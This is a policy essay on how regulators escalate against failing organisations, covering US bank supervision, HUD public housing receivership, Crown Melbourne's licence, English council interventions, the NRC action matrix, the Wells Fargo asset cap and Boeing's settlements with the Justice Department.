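Supervisors had identified weaknesses at both banks since 2018. The Federal Reserve issued 68 formal findings to Silicon Valley Bank from 2018 until it failed, and 15 of these concerned risk management or liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand. In 2020 examiners found that the bank's tests showed ample liquidity, although the tests did not show how it would fare in a crisis of 30 days or less. But by 2021 they had found "foundational shortcomings" in its liquidity testing and planning. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

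In 2018, the FDIC recommended that Signature improve its liquidity tests and its plan for emergency funding. Those recommendations were still open when the bank failed. The FDIC took its only enforcement action against the bank one day before the failure.

In March 2024, GAO estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund about $22.5 billion. Its November follow-up, also published as *Bank Supervision* (2024), gave an estimated net loss of $3.2 billion.

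The 1991 law lets regulators respond to problems other than low capital. If a bank is in an unsafe condition or engages in unsafe practices, the regulator may, after notice and a chance for a hearing, treat it more strictly than its capital alone would require. But the regulator doesn't have to use this power, and it can only downgrade a well-capitalised bank to adequately capitalised, which brings few new restrictions.

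The 1991 legislation also told regulators to set numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings, so that they would act before capital fell. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for numbers and gave regulators wide discretion over the standards. The Federal Reserve told GAO that it had not used this part of the law to escalate concerns, and the FDIC said it had done so three times since January 2018. This suggests that an optional early trigger will change little, though it does not prove neglect, because both agencies had other enforcement powers that they preferred.

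### Triggers based on management and risk

GAO proposed that Congress require regulators to act early and forcefully based on measures other than capital, such as poor management, exposure to changes in interest rates, or too many loans of one kind. It also asked the Federal Reserve to give examiners measurable criteria. The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors to consider before an enforcement action, including the number of open findings, but did not specify how many findings would be enough to justify one. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

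Federal Reserve officials replied that specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerge. FDIC officials thought the new triggers would cost little to adopt and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but they warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

The FDIC's warning is a good argument against a trigger tied to one kind of asset. Many of the banks that failed after 2007 had lent heavily on commercial property, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from securities. The warning is a weaker argument against a trigger based on uncorrected findings, because such a trigger doesn't require anyone to predict the source of the next crisis. If examiners find a new kind of risk and the bank doesn't correct it, that counts towards the trigger.

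The FDIC moved towards such a trigger in August 2023. It told examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a serious finding recurred or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. GAO calculated that the rule would have required examiners to consider action against Signature as early as 2019, although they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation the expected response.

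Since then, GAO's main proposals have made little progress. GAO reported that Congress had not acted by February 2026 and that the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures on 7 August 2026. In 2010, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to write a rule on early intervention at large bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but has never finished it. According to GAO, the FDIC has withdrawn a 2023 proposal for enforceable standards on governance and risk management.

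Regulators have instead moved towards financial measures, as the OCC did when it deleted its policy on persistent weaknesses. A joint rule by the OCC and FDIC also allows examiners to report less significant weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which a bank need not correct or show to its board (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

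The new standard would not necessarily stop examiners from acting against another Silicon Valley Bank, because harm to liquidity and losses from market movements still count. But examiners who found poor liquidity tests at a bank with strong capital would have to show that the defect could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. This is hard to show while the bank is doing well, which is when it has the most time to fix the defect.

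A mandatory trigger can stop a regulator from ignoring a bad measurement, but the measurement may still come too late. Capital ratios are fairly hard to dispute, but they usually fall late. Judgements about management come earlier but are less certain, and examiners who dislike the consequences can soften them. It therefore makes sense for the two kinds of evidence to trigger different duties. A serious finding that stays uncorrected for a set period could oblige the regulator to issue a formal order, which does relatively little harm to a sound bank if the examiners are wrong. The duty to appoint a receiver could still depend on stronger evidence, such as exhausted capital or failure to comply with the order. Under such a rule, Signature would probably have received an order in 2019, about four years before it failed. The order would not have guaranteed that the bank fixed its problems,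 but the FDIC would have learned much sooner whether its managers were able and willing to fix them.

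## The time allowed to fix the problem

Without a deadline, managers who are making no progress can always say that repairs are under way. A remediation window sets the date after which that answer is no longer acceptable.

The other terms of the repair period can matter more than its length. If the period starts when the two sides agree on a repair plan, the organisation has a reason to negotiate slowly, so it is better to start it with a notice that the regulator can send without the organisation's agreement. Interim targets show whether the organisation is using the time. Somebody also has to judge whether the repairs worked. An organisation that certifies its own repairs has a conflict of interest, but an outsider who has spent two years helping with them may also be reluctant to report that they failed.

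Extensions are also awkward, because a regulator that can always grant one has no real deadline, but without them it will sometimes take over an organisation a month before the organisation would have fixed the problem. The last issue is the default, meaning what happens if time runs out and no official acts. It is easy to overlook because laws mostly describe what officials are supposed to do.

### Public housing in the United States

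In the United States, local agencies run public housing with federal money. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) scores them on matters such as vacancies, uncollected rent and outstanding maintenance, and labels the worst performers "troubled".

Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the time allowed starts when an agency receives HUD's first notice that it is troubled. If the agency has more than 250 homes, HUD sends an independent team to assess its management, unless a recent review has already done so. HUD must also seek an agreement with the agency that sets targets and the rewards or sanctions attached to them. Negotiations count towards the time allowed, so the agency gains no time by prolonging them.

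After one year, the agency must have closed at least half the gap between its score and the passing score, which is 60 according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), an advocacy group. After two years, it must no longer be rated troubled. An agency that starts at 40 therefore needs 50 after one year and 60 after two. The two-year deadline can be somewhat later in practice, because HUD uses the first assessment at least 24 months after the notice.

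If the agency misses either target and has 1,250 or more homes, HUD "shall" ask a court to appoint a receiver. For a smaller agency, HUD can do the same or take possession itself and appoint an administrative receiver, who answers to HUD instead of a court. HUD may also take possession of a large agency while the court case is pending, so the old managers can't stay in charge by dragging out the case.

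The one-year target lets HUD act sooner on agencies that are barely improving. An agency that moves from 40 to 43 in its first year will probably not reach 60 in its second. But repairs rarely proceed at a steady pace. Another agency might spend its first year hiring managers and replacing its accounting system, and rise from 40 to 48 that year and to 65 the next. The rule would put both agencies under a receiver after the first year. A milder consequence for missing the first target, such as a monitor, would make more sense, with takeover reserved for missing the second.

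For years, however, HUD did not apply the rule. The department's procedures require the office that supervises housing agencies to refer a case to an assistant secretary, who then starts the takeover. *HUD Has Not Referred Troubled Public Housing Agencies*, a summary by the department's inspector general (HUD OIG), identified 18 agencies that had stayed troubled for more than two years without a referral. The full report (HUD OIG, 2020) found that staff training suggested remedies that the law allows only during those two years. For at least 11 years, the office had also not sent Congress the annual report on troubled agencies that the law requires.

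The word "shall" therefore did not ensure that HUD acted. A bank regulator must give written reasons for waiting beyond the 90-day deadline for closing a nearly insolvent bank, but HUD's staff could let a deadline pass by not sending a form. Residents of a troubled agency can petition HUD to act, and if HUD plans to do something other than what they asked for, it must tell them in writing what it plans and why. This is a useful check, but it relies on tenants knowing about the deadline.

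### Crown Melbourne and the reversed burden of proof

Crown Melbourne holds the only casino licence in Melbourne, in the Australian state of Victoria. In 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, found the company unsuitable to hold the licence. Crown had facilitated or ignored money laundering, underpaid casino tax, encouraged customers to gamble beyond their means and given regulators false information. The failure was persistent, because Crown had also been dismissive of the regulator's earlier recommendations.

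The royal commission did not recommend cancelling the licence immediately, because it thought a reform programme already under way would probably work. Crown got two years to become suitable again. New legislation placed a Special Manager in the company, who could give it directions and had to report on its progress. According to *Crown Casino*, a summary by the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission, the same legislation raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million.

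The default was much harsher than in public housing. Crown would automatically lose its licence unless the VGCCC was "clearly satisfied" that the company was suitable and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest. The VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) interpreted "clearly satisfied" as a state of "actual persuasion".

A rule like this reverses the burden of proof. Suppose that a regulator normally cancels a licence only if it is at least 75% sure that the company is unsuitable. After two years of reform, it thinks there is an even chance that the changes are real, so the company keeps its licence. Now suppose that the company keeps its licence only if the regulator is at least 75% sure that it *is* suitable. On the same evidence, the company loses it. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear, but they give opposite results whenever the regulator puts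 the chance of suitability between 25% and 75%. (The Victorian law doesn't use percentages.)

Reversing the burden of proof also gives a company less reason to hide information. Before the royal commission, Crown had slowed investigations by redacting documents unnecessarily and misusing claims of legal privilege. Missing documents weaken the regulator's case when it has to prove that a company is unsuitable, but they hurt the company when it has to persuade the regulator that it is suitable.

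A sound company with poor records could lose its licence. I expect few lawmakers to accept that risk for every licensed business, but it is easier to justify after an inquiry has established serious wrongdoing.

The threat of cancellation also had to be believable. If no other operator had been ready, cancelling the licence would have closed the Melbourne casino, and the regulator might have convinced itself that Crown had done enough to keep it. The VGCCC therefore spent part of the two years preparing for a new operator to take over, and Crown paid for the work.

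On 13 March 2024 the VGCCC decided that it was clearly satisfied on both points, and Crown kept its licence. By then most of the company's directors were independent, and customers could use gaming machines only with a card that enforced limits they had set in advance. Progress had not been immediate, and the regulator recorded that Crown's response to the first disciplinary cases after the royal commission was not that of a suitable company.

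It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the default, because in the same two years the investment firm Blackstone bought Crown's parent company, the state tightened the law, and the VGCCC fined Crown A$250 million. The decision also relies in several places on "no evidence" of continued wrongdoing, which seems closer to the ordinary burden of proof than the reversed one. But a Special Manager with access to the company had spent two years looking, so the absence of evidence means more than it otherwise would.

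Crown had not finished its reforms. The VGCCC's *Special Manager's Final Report* (2023) describes a transformation plan with milestones for the next three years, and the VGCCC said it would direct Crown to complete the remaining work and report on it. Without the power to do this, the VGCCC would have had to either cancel the licence of a company that had completed most of its reforms or leave it unsupervised.

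### English councils and directions that expire

English councils have a legal duty of "best value", which requires them to keep improving how they work. The government's *Draft Best Value Guidance July 2026* (2026) describes what usually happens when a council seems to be failing. Officials first send its chief executive a private letter and typically follow progress for up to 12 months. If they are still concerned, they issue a public Best Value Notice, which ministers usually review after six or 12 months. A council that goes through both stages can therefore be under warning for about two years before any formal intervention, although ministers can skip either stage.

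To go further, the minister must be satisfied that the council is failing in its duty, and can send in an inspector if there is too little evidence. The minister then announces that he or she is "minded to" intervene, and the council generally has ten working days to respond. *Rayner expected to send in commissioners to Bedford BC* (Peters, 2026) reported that Bedford reached this stage in October 2026.

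After considering the responses, the minister can issue directions, which are binding orders to take specific actions. The minister can also appoint envoys, who mainly advise and monitor, or commissioners, who can exercise functions of the council, such as control over its finances and senior appointments. Commissioners seldom use these powers, according to the draft guidance, but the council knows they could.

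Directions have an end date and lapse unless the minister issues new ones. If the minister does nothing, the council regains control whether or not it has fixed anything. There is a good reason for this default, since voters elected the council and a minister should not be able to run it indefinitely through inattention. But the deadline puts no pressure on the council's leaders to fix the problem, because they can regain control just by waiting.

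In practice, ministers renew interventions. Commissioners have been at Slough, west of London, since December 2021. UK Parliament's *Local Government Best Value* (2024), the record of a ministerial statement, shows that in November 2024 the government issued new directions to run until 30 November 2026. It reappointed three commissioners and appointed the interim chief executive as a fourth. The government had received two responses to its proposal, one from the council, which supported it, and one from a respondent who was worried about the pace and impact of the intervention so far.

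That worry was justified. McGovern (2026), in *Slough Borough Council*, told Parliament that internal audit had improved but that the tentative progress in an earlier report did not appear to have lasted. With nine months left, the minister's *Letter to SBC Commissioners* (2026) noted that the commissioners did not expect Slough to meet its duty by the November 2026 deadline, and the government ordered an external review.

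Nottingham did better. The government appointed commissioners there in February 2024 and concluded two years later that the council was meeting its duty in most areas, though not in continuous improvement or service delivery. UK Parliament's *Local Government Best Value* (2026) records that the government replaced the commissioners with envoys in March 2026 and limited each envoy to 75 days a year. The new directions run until 30 September 2027. The government thus extended the intervention but made it lighter. The rule for Crown's licence did not allow this, because the company could only keep the licence or lose it.

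### The three windows compared

| | US public housing | Crown Melbourne | English councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | HUD's first notice that the agency is troubled | A two-year reform period after the royal commission | The minister's directions, often after earlier warnings |
| Interim checks | Half the gap closed after one year | Reports by the Special Manager | Reports by envoys or commissioners; targets vary |
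| Who judges | HUD, from the agency's score | The VGCCC | The minister |
| Extension | None in the two-year rule | None used, but supervision continued | By new directions |
| Intended result of failure | A receiver, or possession by HUD | Loss of the licence | New or stronger directions |
| Result if officials do nothing | The old managers stay | Crown loses its licence | The council gets its powers back |

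The last row explains much of the difference between these regimes. HUD's rule looks almost as strict as Crown's on paper, but if officials had done nothing, Crown would have gone out of business, while a housing agency would have carried on as before.

### Paperwork and delay

The main objection to remediation windows is that they reward organisations for writing documents and letting time pass. Tower Hamlets, a borough in east London, is good evidence of this. Reed (2026), then the minister responsible for councils, told Parliament that after a year of intervention the council had not got beyond planning. The envoys there reported that its leaders' energy went into "managing the message and writing a plan".

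Governments are partly responsible for this, because a plan is often among the first things they demand. Nottingham's council, for instance, had three months to prepare one. It is easy to check whether a plan was delivered on time, so a council and the government can both report success before anything has changed.

Interim targets help if they measure results. HUD's indicators include how long an agency takes to repair and relet an empty home, and an agency can't improve that figure just by writing a plan. Managers can still manipulate such numbers, for example by marking maintenance jobs as complete when they aren't, so an outsider has to check a sample. At Crown, the Special Manager looked at whether the board acted independently in practice, which its written charter could not have shown.

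An interim check also lets the regulator act before the deadline. In March 2026 Reed gave the Tower Hamlets envoys reserve powers over the council's finances, decision-making and senior appointments. He also made the council replace its improvement board with one led by the envoys. The council had still lost a year, but would have lost more if the government had waited for the original directions to expire.

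Adverse defaults reduce the incentive to delay repairs. Suppose a company makes an extra $50 million a year because its controls are weak, and its licence is worth $1 billion. Delaying repairs for two years would gain it $100 million, so delay is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. If the regulator had to gather proof and bring a case, the owners might put that chance at 5% and decide to delay. If the company would lose its licence by default, they might put the chance at 50%, which makes the expected loss $500 million, five times the gain from delay.

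Like any penalty, an adverse default works only on organisations that are able to change. Slough's commissioners described a lack of strategic focus, so the council probably needed skilled people during the window more than a threat at the end of it. An adverse default is also harder to design for an elected body. Parliament could keep commissioners in place until a minister was satisfied with the council, but then local democracy would stay suspended if the minister neglected the matter.

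Soft windows may also help explain two complaints in *Lessons learnt from best value interventions 2025* (2026), a study of 24 councils by the local government ministry (MHCLG) and the research firm Verian. Participants widely agreed that interventions start too late, and those outside the ministry commonly said that interventions last too long. The two problems may be connected, since a council that spends two years answering warnings without fixing much has more to repair when the commissioners arrive.

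### When to allow no window

Giving an organisation time to fix a fault makes sense only if the public can tolerate the fault in the meantime. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance each month of causing $500 million of damage. Over six months, the chance of damage is about 11%, and the expected damage is $57 million. If the regulator could intervene today and remove the risk for $20 million, it should do so. If the possible damage were only $50 million, the expected damage would fall to $5.7 million, and the regulator should give the organisation the six months. The case for waiting is weaker if the damage would be irreversible.

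Even then, the regulator can often stop the dangerous activity at once and give the organisation months to fix its controls before the activity resumes. A delay in fixing them then harms the organisation more than the public.

Giving an organisation time to fix a problem is also pointless if it can't carry out the repair. In January 2024 an independent review of the South Wales fire service described widespread bullying and harassment and serious management failings. The next month the Welsh Government transferred the fire authority's functions to four commissioners, because it had concluded that the service could not reform itself. The service was given no time to fix itself first, but reform has still been slow. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government extends scandal-hit fire service intervention* reports that the commissioners will stay until after the 2027 local elections, because the changes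 are not yet secure enough to survive a return to local control.

Dishonesty is a less clear-cut case. Crown had misled its regulators and still got two years to fix its problems, but with a Special Manager inside the company. That seems a reasonable compromise when the organisation is able to reform and the outsider can see enough to catch it lying.

The rules for housing agencies and councils both allow faster action. English ministers can skip the period for responses if the matter is urgent enough. HUD can seek a receiver or take possession before the two years are up if an agency commits a "substantial default", a serious breach of its obligations to HUD or of its recovery agreement. Any period allowed for fixing problems needs a similar clause, because otherwise an organisation that falsified its progress reports in the third month could be safe from takeover until the twenty-fourth.

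## Measures between a warning and a takeover

A regulator that can only warn an organisation or take it over will often just warn it again, even after the deadline for repair has passed. Takeover is expensive, interrupts the organisation's services to the public, and can look excessive for the latest failure. Most regulators therefore have measures in between. They can inspect the organisation more, cap its activities or send in a monitor. A set of such measures, ordered by severity, is called an escalation ladder.

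### Why mild measures need severe ones behind them

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the best-known theory of these ladders. It advises regulators to start with persuasion, get tougher if a firm resists and ease off once the firm cooperates. In its pyramid of measures, persuasion is at the wide base because regulators should use it most, and closure or loss of licence is at the narrow top.

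Regulators try persuasion first because it is cheap and many firms will comply once they understand what is wrong. Treating an honest mistake as an offence may also discourage managers from volunteering information. But some firms would ignore advice if there were no consequences for doing so. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that regulators can rely on gentle persuasion if they also hold severe powers, and called such regulators "Benign Big Guns". English commissioners, who rarely use their powers over councils, work on the same principle.

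A final step that is too damaging to use deters little, and a much smaller penalty can deter more if the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose a power company saves $10 million by neglecting its controls. Losing its licence would cost it $500 million, but would also leave a region short of electricity, so the owners put the chance that the regulator will revoke it at 1%. Their expected loss is $5 million, so neglect is profitable. If the regulator also has a $20 million fine that it would impose 60% of the time, the fine alone brings an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the company saves.

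Ayres and Braithwaite accept the objection as it applies to a regulator whose only sanction is drastic. They reply that the regulator needs milder sanctions too, which is why Braithwaite had called "a hierarchy of lesser sanctions" crucial. Milder sanctions also make the drastic one easier to use. A company that has ignored a warning, a fine and a restriction gets less sympathy than a first offender, so the public will tolerate more disruption when the regulator acts against it. If the power company's owners think that refusing to pay the fine would raise the chance of losing the licence to 10%, refusal costs them $50 million on average, and they will pay the $20 million fine.

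Escalating measures work only if somebody could eventually take over the company. A company that the public can't do without may be able to defy each lesser measure in turn. The Victorian regulator dealt with that problem at Crown by preparing for another operator to run the casino.

### The nuclear action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually explicit scale of escalating measures for nuclear power plants. It adopted the system in 2000 because the previous one had a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the agency's staff.

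The NRC assesses each reactor every quarter on seven "cornerstones", such as emergency preparedness and the protection of workers from radiation. These cover three areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and security. The NRC uses inspectors' findings and nearly 20 performance indicators that the owners report (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011). One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns.

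Each finding or indicator gets a colour. For findings, Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high, according to Power Magazine. For many equipment faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is Green, from there to one in 100,000 is White, from there to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything larger is Red.

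The colours determine which of the five columns of the "action matrix" a reactor falls in. The table uses the column names in the NRC's manual and leaves out some less common routes.

| Column | Usual way in | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is Green | Carries out the standard inspections and leaves the owner to fix minor problems |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in a broad area | Checks whether the owner has found and fixed the cause |
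| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow, or three Whites in a broad area | Also makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One Red, several Yellows, or a cornerstone that stays degraded for more than a year | Examines the plant's management and safety culture as a whole |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the owner to run the plant safely | Keeps the plant shut |

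Suppose inspectors discover that a backup pump would have failed in an emergency and grade the finding White. The reactor moves to column 2, and the owner has to explain why the pump was faulty and why nobody noticed. If a supplemental inspection confirms that the owner has dealt with the cause, the reactor can return to column 1. If the real cause was poor maintenance across the plant, more findings will probably follow and the reactor will move to column 3. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), the regional office handles columns 2 and 3, and headquarters becomes involved in columns 4 and 5.

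The ladder therefore requires the NRC to investigate the cause of a failure before it does anything more drastic. A reactor can also reach Column 4 without a Red finding if a cornerstone stays degraded for long enough.

Much of the information comes from resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant. Each operating plant has at least two, who observe its work daily and can respond quickly when something goes wrong. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee as saying that NRC inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find". Reactor owners fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, but the money goes to the agency, and an owner can't choose its inspectors. Resident inspectors are a useful precedent for embedded evaluators at AI companies.

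### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC has kept its resident inspectors but is cutting inspections. In July 2025 it told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples each procedure allows, instead of aiming for more as before. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a larger revision. Together with the 2025 changes and a separate plan for security, it reduces standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspection at a typical site with two reactors would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

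The NRC also raised the threshold for documenting findings of very low significance, so inspectors will record fewer of them, but owners must still correct every violation. In April the commissioners approved the security plan, under which the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe as owners lead them, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported.

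King justifies the cuts by arguing that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the system's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average yearly number of findings and indicators worse than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, though King attributes some of that drop to a change in how the agency grades security problems. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the five procedures the NRC eliminated for resident inspectors had not identified many problems, and that the agency moved their most important parts into other procedures.

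Critics doubt that the industry will do as well with less supervision. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed Nilsen to the Fukushima disaster, where the operator had overlooked safety problems in its own inspections. The employee who praised the inspectors' finds expected the cuts to make inspectors miss things, but not to cause another major accident.

Good results under heavy inspection don't show how plants will perform under lighter inspection. The cuts could also weaken the ladder, because a reactor moves up it only if somebody finds the faults. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding any given White fault in a year. If that chance depends only on their hours, a 38% cut reduces it to 35%. The chance that they find all three faults needed for column 3 falls by about two-thirds, from 12.5% to about 4%. The real effect should be smaller, because the NRC is trying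 to cut the least productive hours. Even so, after the cuts it will be harder to tell whether a plant stays in column 1 because it has no serious faults or because nobody has looked for them.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

An activity cap puts pressure on an organisation without requiring inspectors to find each fault. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The limit was $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). The bank could still make new loans as long as its total assets stayed within the limit.

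To get the cap removed, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and complete a third-party review of the improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025). The bank said the first condition covered the effectiveness of its board and its firm-wide programmes for compliance and operational risk (Wells Fargo, 2025). The Federal Reserve also said that the bank would replace three directors, according to *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), a notice from ICBA, a trade group for smaller banks.

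The cap had no end date, so if officials did nothing it stayed in place. It also became more expensive every year. Suppose the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned a profit of 1% on the extra assets. The cap would then have cost it about $600 million in the first year and $4.5 billion in the seventh, or $17 billion over the seven years. A fine of $17 billion would have been hard to impose in 2018, and once the bank had paid it, the fine would have given its managers no further reason to hurry. (The true cost depends on how fast the bank would have grown, which nobody knows, and on how far it could switch to business that needs fewer assets.)

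A cap can also hurt customers, because a bank at its limit has to turn some away. In April 2020, when the US government wanted banks to lend quickly to small businesses during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve exempted those emergency loans from the cap. The exemption was sensible, but it shows that a cap on an important company is hard to maintain in a crisis.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after deciding that the bank had met all the conditions. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" in a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). No one can say how much the cap contributed, because the bank also had a new chief executive from 2019 and was under several other orders.

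The repairs took more than seven years, even though the bank had a strong and growing reason to finish them. This suggests that the bank found them difficult rather than unimportant. If so, the cap's main benefit may have been to stop the bank from getting bigger while its controls were poor.

### How a firm gets a monitor

Criminal prosecutors can agree not to pursue a charge against a company with weak controls, or to recommend a lighter sentence, if the company accepts a monitor. The monitor tests the company's compliance programme for a few years, recommends changes and reports to the prosecutors.

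The US Justice Department's current policy on monitors dates from May 2025. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) requires prosecutors to first weigh the benefits of a monitor against the cost and the disruption to the business. If they decide that a monitor is needed, the company nominates three to five candidates and says which it prefers. The prosecutors interview them all, can ask for more names, and recommend one to a committee of senior officials.

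The company pays the monitor, which creates two opposite conflicts of interest. A monitor who bills by the hour earns more by finding more to investigate. But companies nominate the candidates, so a monitor who wants to work again also has a reason to be lenient. For example, if the next appointment would be worth $10 million and a harsh report would cut the monitor's chance of getting it from 40% to 20%, the report would cost the monitor $2 million in expected fees.

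The department has tried to limit both conflicts. Its policy requires a cap on hourly rates, and officials must approve the monitor's cost estimate before each phase of the work. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards. The previous policy required at least three years, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. But neither waiting period covers the next company that might nominate the same person.

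Letting the government choose the monitor also has risks. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, picked a firm run by the former attorney general John Ashcroft to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer, for fees that could reach $52 million. The next year the Justice Department issued principles for selecting monitors and told prosecutors to avoid conflicts of interest.

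It would be better for the company to pay a fee to a public agency, which would choose the monitor from a published list and pay them. This is close to how the NRC's resident inspectors work. The company would still bear the cost, but it would have no influence over the monitor's next job. A court could also appoint the monitor, which would at least take the choice away from the officials who negotiated the settlement.

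### Boeing's three settlements

These details mattered in the case of the aircraft maker Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about software that affected the plane's flight controls. The department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and the victims' families, and maintained an effective anti-fraud programme for three years. The department did not require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

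In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. According to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had strengthened its compliance department but had not sufficiently extended its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing and quality. The main example was work done out of sequence, in which employees correct a missed or faulty step later in assembly, sometimes after removing parts that others have already installed. In its own assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified this as a risk that could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft. But senior executives prioritised keeping planes moving through the factories, and the compliance department took no part in the assessments.

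In July 2024 Boeing agreed with the US Justice Department to plead guilty and accept a monitor. The court rejected that deal, and the department replaced it with a more lenient one in May 2025.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Who chooses | Nobody | The department, from six candidates, of whom Boeing could reject one | Boeing, with the department's approval |
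| Length | Three years | Three years | Two years, with a possible third |
| If Boeing rejects a recommendation | Does not apply | No breach of probation | Boeing explains why |

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea deal for two reasons (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). The deal said that the Justice Department would choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion, which O'Connor thought would bring race into the choice. It also gave the court no part in choosing the monitor and prevented it from treating Boeing's refusal to follow the monitor's advice as a breach of probation. O'Connor noted that the department had already supervised Boeing for three years and, by its own account, had failed to make the company comply.

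The 2025 agreement answered the first objection but made the second problem worse. The consultant observes Boeing's tests of its own controls but may not review the substance of its engineering or manufacturing decisions, and the reports are generally confidential. As a safeguard, the consultant must tell the department immediately if a crime is suspected or if Boeing withholds necessary information without good reason. Boeing also had to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

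The department argued that Boeing had improved and that the FAA had supervised it more closely since January 2024. Under the department's policy, supervision by another regulator can make a monitor unnecessary, but a history of crime under that regulator's supervision counts in favour of appointing one. Boeing had admitted to deceiving the FAA, so FAA supervision is a weak reason to do without a monitor, and it has some force only because the FAA was by then watching much more closely.

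O'Connor agreed with the families that the new deal failed to secure enough accountability. But the law gave judges very little power to stop prosecutors from dropping a charge, so he dismissed the case in November 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, according to the Justice Department's chronology of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

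Boeing therefore faced milder measures after a breach than before it. It can still formally be prosecuted if it breaks the new agreement, but the families argued that the time limit for the original charge had passed, and the judge did not decide whether they were right. Boeing is also a major defence contractor and one of only two large makers of big airliners, so any government would hesitate to use a penalty that might cripple it. This is the objection to the "big gun" in practice. The department could have used intermediate measures, including a monitor whom Boeing didn't choose, but in the end it did not.

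### Matching the measure to the cause

A ladder of escalating measures works best on an organisation that resists because compliance is expensive. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, contrast this ladder with an approach in which the regulator first asks why the organisation fails to comply. A regulator can combine the two by using the early steps of the ladder to identify the reason for the failure.

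If managers don't know what is wrong, more inspection or a monitor is the right response, and usually the cheapest. An outsider can tell them that a documented control isn't being carried out, or that two departments each believe the other is checking something. But reports add little once managers have the information. Boeing, for example, knew about the risks of out-of-sequence work and still kept the production line moving.

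An organisation that gains from weak controls needs a measure that removes the gain. If the gain comes from growth or speed, a cap removes it directly. After the accident in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. While the limit lasts, Boeing gets little benefit from rushing work and can build more only by satisfying the FAA. A cap does much less if a company profits by leaving safety jobs unfilled while staying the same size. A recurring fine or an order to hire the staff would then be better.

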